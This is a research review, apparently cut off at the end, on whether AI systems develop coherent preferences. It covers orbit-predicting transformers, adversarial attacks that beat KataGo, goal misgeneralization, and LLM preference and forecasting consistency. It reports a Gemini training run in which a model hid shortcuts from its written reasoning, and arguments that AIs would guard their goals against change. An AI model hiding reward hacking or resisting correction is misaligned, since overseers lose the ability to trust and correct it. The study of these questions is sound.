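Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

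They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it already used forces to predict orbits, it should need few examples to do this. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and tested it on five separate samples. For each sample, they used a computer search to find the formula that best described the network's answers. The search returned a different formula each time, and three of the five left out distance. When they trained a comparison model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

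The evidence doesn't establish that the network used five conflicting laws. If its answers were merely bad, the search would still have found a different formula in each sample by fitting their errors. A further test gives better evidence of inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 100 artificial quantities, each a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network tended to give different answers for solar systems in very similar states, and similar answers for ones in very different states.

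Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this imperfectly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the learned codes, they got an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. The network needed accurate distances to work out a force that depends on distance.

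Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from small mistakes. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions available | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

The network's internal activity encoded Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly when it was given a long history of positions, but it encoded Newton's force when it was given only two. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next, because over short intervals Newton's equation determines it from the current position and the one before.

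The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, so selection for accuracy would favour ellipses over forces. Fitting ellipses is a coherent way to predict ordinary orbits, but it would presumably fail if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues only speculate about such cases. They looked for forces inside their networks but did not repeat the tests in which the original network had to learn new quantities. Their results therefore explain why the first network did badly and show that a transformer can do better, but do not establish that the better networks stay consistent in new tasks.

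### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. The strongest programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. They train on vast numbers of games, but always against an opponent that shares their habits.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that an attacking program could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a loop of stones and then captures it. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move and plays at a superhuman level with about 64 search steps per move, but the attacker could still win when KataGo used ten million. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs. One member of the research team learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's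 help.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests a cause of the mistake in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview. A group is safe if it encloses two secure empty points, called eyes. You can usually judge whether an eye is secure by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This rule can fail when the group forms a loop. Loops are very rare in self-play, so a network that relies on something like this rule loses almost nothing in training. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

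In the terms used earlier, *p* is close to zero in self-play, and an attacker raises it to nearly one. KataGo's mistake is mostly a false belief about which stones are safe, but it also involves some inconsistency. A position should be worth as much as the one that best play by both sides leads to. KataGo's assessments therefore conflict if it rates its position as winning, plays the moves it considers best, and a few moves later rates its position as lost. Search can reveal such a conflict in advance, which may be why most attacks succeed less often when KataGo searches more.

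### What further training repaired

Wu began correcting the problem in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with looped groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The first was nine rounds in which an attacker searched for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The second was a new Go program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods.

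KataGo's extra training worked against the original attacker, which no longer won at all. But new attackers then beat all three defended programs.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
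| KataGo after nine rounds | Long loop | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer-based program | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, so a group the attacker seemed to have lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

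Most of the new attacks still used loops. The variants differ only slightly to a human and are about equally easy for one to defend against, but learning to handle one variant did not reliably help KataGo with the next. This is good evidence for premise 4 of the argument for leftover inconsistencies, that repairs do not spread to cases that training never penalised.

The defences gave some protection against new attacks. The attack with the long loop won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new loop attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. However, finding a new attack still took fairly little computing power. The attacker that won 42% of its games after the nine rounds had used 26% as much computing power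 as KataGo's training, and the one with the long loop had used less than 5%.

The transformer-based program is also vulnerable, so convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same weaknesses never exploits them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less compute so that a program can train against many more of them.

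Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Fights between groups depend on how many empty points surround each group, how large their eyes are, and whether other groups are involved. These features combine in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover them all. The network will still misjudge some rare combination, whereas humans usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

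### Which goal the coin teaches

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the right. A computer can generate as many levels as researchers want. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents trained on enough levels for long enough learn to play almost optimally on all levels, including ones they have never seen.

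*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents often missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner likewise went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

These agents consistently pursue a wrong goal, like the earlier agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors. They still avoid obstacles skilfully, and their choices make sense if they are trying to reach the end of the level.

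Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels was tested on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. It got the coin in only 59% of them, and it may have collected many of those coins in passing. The obstacles varied across the training levels, so the agent learned to get past them, but the coin was always in the same place.

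Varying the coin's position during training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. The larger that share, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. A later study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in a level, although training had never put one in the other 80%.

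Here the correction spread well beyond the penalised cases, as the argument from economy predicts. The result may differ from the one in Go because a network can detect a coin more easily than it can tell whether a looped group is safe. A coin looks the same wherever it is, but the safety of a looped group depends on many details of the surrounding stones. If so, variety in training is a poor guide to how far a correction will spread unless we also know how hard the general rule is to learn.

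### Equal scores, different networks

CoinRun's original training levels fit two goals equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of this problem, in which one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose two networks learn to read medical scans from the same examples, starting from different random weights. Both might read 95% of scans from the original hospital correctly, but at a new hospital one might read 90% correctly and the other 70%.

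The two networks can disagree without either being incoherent. But if training leaves so much of a network's behaviour undetermined, it may also leave different inconsistencies in networks with the same score. A cycle in one network's preferences would then be weak evidence of a cycle in another's, even if both were trained on the same data.

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs are the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, an apple or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures.

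The two kinds of network produced the same images in different ways. In the Picbreeder networks, single units often corresponded to meaningful parts of the picture, such as features of a face, and changing one weight tended to alter the whole image in a meaningful way. The networks trained by gradient descent were fragmented and disorganised, and similar changes spoiled their images incoherently. The difference remained when the researchers changed many weights at once in random directions, so it doesn't seem to depend on which weights they picked.

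This difference can't be seen in the picture, which both networks produce without mistakes. Gradient descent had to match one image, and any weights that did so were good enough. On Picbreeder, each network's ancestors had to produce a series of different pictures that people liked, which favoured networks in which small changes led to new and recognisable images. This resembles the case for broad training, except that the variety came from successive goals rather than from many tasks at once.

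The experiment changed the networks' weights rather than putting them in new situations, so it doesn't show that patchwork networks give inconsistent answers. But further training also changes weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same pairs of networks and concludes that the well-organised ones are better at keeping what they have learned when they learn something new. If this also holds for larger networks, two systems that pass every consistency test today could differ in how consistent they remain after further training.

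## Are large language models more consistent than their training required?

Large language models have the broadest training of any AI systems, so they are the main test of the argument from economy. If general coherence is the most efficient way to handle many varied tasks, these models should be consistent even about things they never had to compare during training.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such consistency in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and used the share of answers for each outcome as the model's probability of choosing it.

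They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², which allows for noise. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The more accurately such numbers predict a model's choices, the closer the model is to having a single, noisy ranking.

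Larger models had more consistent preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

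The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and probably few of these comparisons appear in anything people have written. The result therefore looks like good evidence for the argument from economy. It still leaves room for many inconsistencies, because the outcomes also form about 20.7 million groups of three, and if 1% of those are cyclic, there are about 207,000 cycles.

A consistent ranking can also be a bad one. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. But the questions didn't specify what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected. A model might treat the two options as pieces of news and choose the more surprising one, and its choice would then be little evidence of whom it would save.

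### Forced answers and averaged orders

Forced-choice questions make a model answer "A" or "B" even when it has no preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues that added a neutral option to questions about saving people of different nationalities. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time. Some of the preferences that forced choices seem to reveal may therefore only show how a model picks when it has no preference.

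The order of the options often determines which one a model chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 is perfect, but some models strongly favoured one position when two options were nearly identical. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that changing the prompt's wording could make a preference appear or disappear, including the preference for whichever option came first.

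Mazeika and colleagues accounted for the order of the options by averaging each model's choices over both orders. A model that always picks the first option then gets a probability of 50% for each outcome, which counts as indifference. This is reasonable if the model chooses by position only when it has no preference. But averaging can also make conflicting choices look consistent. In the following invented example, a model's choices form a cycle in each order, but the averages don't.

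| Probability of choosing | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the original order, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the reversed order, its choices form the opposite cycle. The averages rank A above B and B above C, although the model's choices don't follow that ranking in either order.

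In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. The six sets of stories ranged from more to less severe, and each model saw every set in both orders, making 60 tests in all.

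In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices among seven principles would do this in about one test in 416. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight tests. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its tests, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* may likewise describe the average over prompts better than the answers to any one prompt. Wasson and colleagues took each probability from the first word of the answer, before the model could reason,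 so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

Cycles also seem to be more common when the options are close. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) asked models to judge different answers to the same question, and the models' preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are very different, so if a model has a rough score for each, the wide gaps between scores should make cycles rarer.

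### One ranking or several

Noise alone doesn't explain the remaining conflicts. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

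Suppose a model has one ranking and adds independent noise to each item's score. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A's and C's scores is larger than either of the others. Chawla and colleagues found that models broke this condition more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

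Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time it answers. The combined choices can then form a cycle, as the company board's votes did. Several rankings often predicted the choices better than one. On the runaway car, the best description of DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices used the equivalent of almost five rankings. For Gemma 4 31B, the best description used only one ranking on the runaway car but about three on jokes.

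But a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. At most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in any single ranking, so in a mixture the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. A model that made each choice 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce their models' choices, and the choices passed only 13 of the 60 tests. Several rankings may therefore describe a model better than one does, but still not exactly.

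Even a model with several rankings could have that structure because it takes less storage than a separate preference for each pair of items. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, while five rankings of them need only 250 scores. Compact storage can therefore prevent most inconsistencies without producing a single set of values.

### Making an option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this principle to test whether the preferences in *Utility Engineering* extend to new cases. The researchers took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, if a statement described a river clean enough to swim in, a stronger version might describe one clean enough to drink from. Each model compared all seven versions with the same 30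 other statements.

A model passed on a comparison statement if it never chose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they didn't fail because they misunderstood which version was better.

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
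|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the mini version. Reasoning improved consistency at all three sizes, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. However, GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

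These percentages don't measure how often a model has cyclic preferences. A model that chooses one version over the comparison statement 90% of the time, and a better version 80% of the time, fails the test without forming a cycle, because it still usually prefers both versions. A model can also pass by giving the same answer for all seven versions. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, which may have raised its score. A more lenient measure of how closely the choices followed a rising trend averaged 0.93 out of 1. The models' preferences mostly rise as the versions improve, but they often dip between one version and the next.

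### What human writing already rewarded

Some of this consistency may come from the training text. People write constantly about health, money, danger and death, and they mostly agree about which of these are good. To predict such writing, a model has to learn roughly how good or bad people consider each thing. It can then compare two things that nobody has compared, just as the learner with scores could rank B above D. Training did not have to penalise a wrong choice between a parrot and property rights for AIs, because predicting text about each already required the model to learn a rating for it.

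But training a model to predict text can also reward inconsistency. Suppose supporters of a policy usually call it by one name and its opponents by another. A model that predicts their writing well should generate favourable text about the policy under the first name and unfavourable text under the second. Next-word training would penalise it if its text were equally favourable under both names.

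The results from Ajayi and colleagues fit this explanation. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the tests about life and species, but only 38% of those about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion, topics on which people disagree more. With reasoning, the rate for life and species rose to 89%, while the other two rates hardly changed. They suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in their training data. Chawla and colleagues similarly trace their models' several rankings to the many people who wrote the training text and the many who rate models' answers.

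Human ratings are another possible source of consistency. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with a reward model, a second network that learns from these ratings to give each answer a single score. This directly encourages the model to behave as though it had one ranking of answers. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the tests by Ajayi and colleagues before this later training and 79.5% afterwards. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because they scored the earlier version from exact probabilities, which reveal even the smallest reversal. The earlier version did slightly better than the finished model on the measure of a rising trend.

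Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also resemble one another more, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. The same data could explain why each model is consistent, because the people who wrote it were already fairly consistent. This wouldn't undermine the argument from economy, since the model would still be extending general ratings to new pairs, but we can't attribute the consistency to breadth alone.

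### Preferences that don't affect the work

A model may state consistent preferences without acting on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, technical incident reports and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

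The models did not work better for outcomes they ranked highly, as they should have if the utilities guided their behaviour. Judges who couldn't see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when told how important it was to perform well, they produced the preferred work in 76.8% of comparisons. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

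This doesn't prove that the models were incoherent, since a model might not believe in the sponsor, or might treat every writing task as deserving the same effort. But we can infer little about how a model will behave in one kind of task from its consistent answers in another. Training on human ratings rewards a model for writing well when a user asks for it, but offers little reward for writing better to bring about an outcome the model ranked highly in a separate test.

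### Probabilities that don't add up

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' beliefs are consistent by asking them to forecast logically related questions in separate conversations, such as whether an event would happen and whether it would not. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

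The earlier agent assigns probability 0.6 to both rain and no rain. In the market that Paleka and colleagues use, a trader who changes a price later receives ln(new/old), where "old" and "new" are the probabilities of the actual outcome before and after the change. The trader's best strategy is to lower both prices to 0.5. If it rains, the trader loses 0.182 on the first question, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182. On the second, the probability that "no rain" is false has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, so the trader gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The total profit is 0.041. If it stays dry, the two amounts swap and the profit is the same.

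For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the general formula is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted any profit at least this large as a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but they give a profit of about 0.057 because errors matter more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

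On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, and 56% of those in which the second question only reworded the first. These models date from 2024, so we can't tell from these figures how often current models fail.

More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One consistency check compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Another checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite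 add up to 1. Its correlations were 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions, so on the news questions the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate.

Across all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, not much higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 between the Brier score and errors on a general knowledge test. Consistency may therefore predict accuracy partly because better models are better at both. Accuracy also produces some consistency. If a model's forecasts for rain and no rain are both within 0.02 of the true probabilities, they must add up to between 0.96 and 1.04. Training that rewarded only accuracy would therefore remove large conflicts between the two forecasts without comparing them.

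A forecaster can pass several of the checks without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues also built a program around GPT-4o-mini that asked related questions and adjusted the answers so that nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The program made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. This is weaker evidence than the failures in Go against the idea that fixing one inconsistency fixes others, because the program changed the model's answers without changing its weights.

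### A larger share of a smaller error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes become more or less random as models improve. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

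Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each, variance falls by half but its share of the error rises from 25% to 50%.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

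The larger model makes a quarter of the error and varies half as much between attempts, but its error-incoherence has doubled.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions. Because those questions tend to be harder, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

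*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, whereas a long one could justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, rather than the reason its answers vary.

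The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger transformers came closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so the share of their error due to variance grew.

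Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves bias unchanged. If the larger model in the table averaged five attempts, its variance would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%. Averaging is easy for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that high error-incoherence is not reassuring if the total error is tiny, because a model could pursue a harmful goal almost perfectly while nearly all of its few mistakes were random. The post adds that by this definition a rock is extremely coherent. Graham and colleagues re-examined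 the study's raw data and report that most of the usual measures of consistency improve with model size.

Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence as decision theory defines it. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A on every attempt would have no variance, so any mistakes in those choices would count as bias. A coherent agent that was indifferent between two options might vary its choice between attempts. The study is good evidence that hard tasks produce unpredictable mistakes, but it doesn't show whether larger models have more or fewer conflicting preferences.

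### Contradictions after narrow training

Graham and colleagues tried to measure contradictions more directly. They wrote 175 questions that were clear enough to have one reading and important enough that a model shouldn't be indifferent to the answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

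They summarised the result as an effective number of positions, *e*ᴴ, where *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that take position *k*. The number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.2 if only one differs from the rest, and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions.

The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable, averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers agreed for 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. But developers have the most reason to train for questions like these, with high stakes and obvious answers, so the models may be consistent here because training rewarded it.

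Models further trained on a narrow set of examples were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, it took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. That version also became worse at arithmetic, so some of its contradictions may reflect general damage. For models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in ordinary examples restored the original consistency, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

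This resembles the earlier result in which networks that had learned a general solution went back to memorising after further training on too few examples. Broad training seems to help produce consistency and maintain it. Narrow training can create unintended contradictions that its examples never penalise.

A penalty can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise models' written reasoning.

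### Success on unfamiliar tasks

The latest models have improved very quickly at tasks designed to be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test of the same name, made up of interactive environments. At the time, humans could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

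These scores make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions from their training. They are weaker evidence about coherence, because a model can solve a task and still have preferences that conflict in choices the task doesn't require. Developers also had eight months to train models on similar problems, so part of the improvement may come from training that penalised the same kind of failure. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups means the model's success still depended heavily on how the testers ran it.

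## Would a capable agent repair inconsistencies that training left?

An agent that can examine itself might find a conflict in its preferences before the conflict harms it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on how self-improving AI would behave, Omohundro (2009) argues that such an AI would differ from animals and firms in this way. Competitors gain by exploiting an agent's irrational choices, so markets and evolution both push towards rationality, but only where somebody is already exploiting a flaw. An AI that studied its own structure would consider every possible vulnerability. It would have a reason to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and would end up close to a maximiser of expected utility.

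Grace makes a similar case for the first of the three routes to coherence, in which an agent reforms itself. The gym program has a reason to change because it would rather keep money than give it away for nothing, even if it has no general liking for consistency. Grace compares the situation to a couple sitting in a parked car because one wants to climb a mountain and the other to swim in the sea. From outside, they look like a couple who are happy where they are, but they will probably drive off once they reach an agreement.

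Grace expects agents that repair their inconsistencies to stay similar to how they were before. For example, an agent that will trade anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about 12 than to develop an unrelated desire.

If this argument works, an agent could lose inconsistencies that training never penalised. Grace adds that, for this to happen, the agent or its maker must have some mechanism for noticing an inconsistency, caring about it and removing it.

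### Choosing which preference to give up

An agent with two different prices for the same thing can settle on a price between them. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such midpoint, but it can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | Choice when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
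| B over C | C, A, B | C |

If the agent compares the repairs by the item each would lead it to choose, its preferences among them also form a cycle, because it prefers C to A, A to B and B to C. Those preferences therefore can't single out one repair. If it would pay 5 units for A over B or B over C, but only 1 for C over A, it could give up the weakest preference. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the three preferences. Grace accepts that there may be no well-defined right way to make the correction, and that what an agent does will depend on its design.

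Any repair also creates a successor that wants something the original agent doesn't. Suppose the original agent would pay 1 unit to get C instead of A, but turns itself into an agent that ranks A above B and B above C. When the successor holds C, it will pay 1 unit to swap it for A. By the original agent's standards, each such swap loses at least 2 units, because the successor pays 1 unit for an item worth at least 1 unit less than the one it gave up.

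A full round of the money pump costs the original agent 3 units. If it expects one round for every ten of these swaps, the repair saves 3 units and costs at least 20. If it expects ten rounds for every swap, the repair saves 30 and may cost as little as 2. So even for a self-examining agent, the case for repair depends on how often the inconsistency does harm. Unlike selection, though, such an agent can count harms it foresees as well as those it met in training.

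An easier remedy is a rule that the agent never pays to get back anything it has already paid to give up. An agent that starts with A would pay for C, pay again for B, and then stop. The rule blocks the money pump but leaves all three preferences unchanged.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives AI systems another reason to be wary of changing themselves. Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens both humans and the AI that made it, because neither can be sure it will share their goals. In one example, an AI that wants to make paper clips copies its goal into a stronger successor. Because that goal counts only the clips an AI makes itself, the two then compete for resources.

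Salib discusses added capability, and the paper clip AI at least has a consistent goal. An agent with cyclic preferences is worse off because it has no such goal to check a successor against. Omohundro also expects AIs to guard their goals, because even a subtle change could make them act badly, by their present standards, for the rest of their existence. This is hard to reconcile with self-repair, since removing a cycle means changing a goal. An agent might postpone the problem by building a successor whose only task is to keep the agent safe and well supplied while the agent works out what it wants.

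### Is the loss bad by the agent's own standards?

Grace also doubts that an incoherent creature should want to reform. The victim of a money pump liked every trade it made, so it could just as well conclude that the total loss doesn't matter as that its preferences are wrong.

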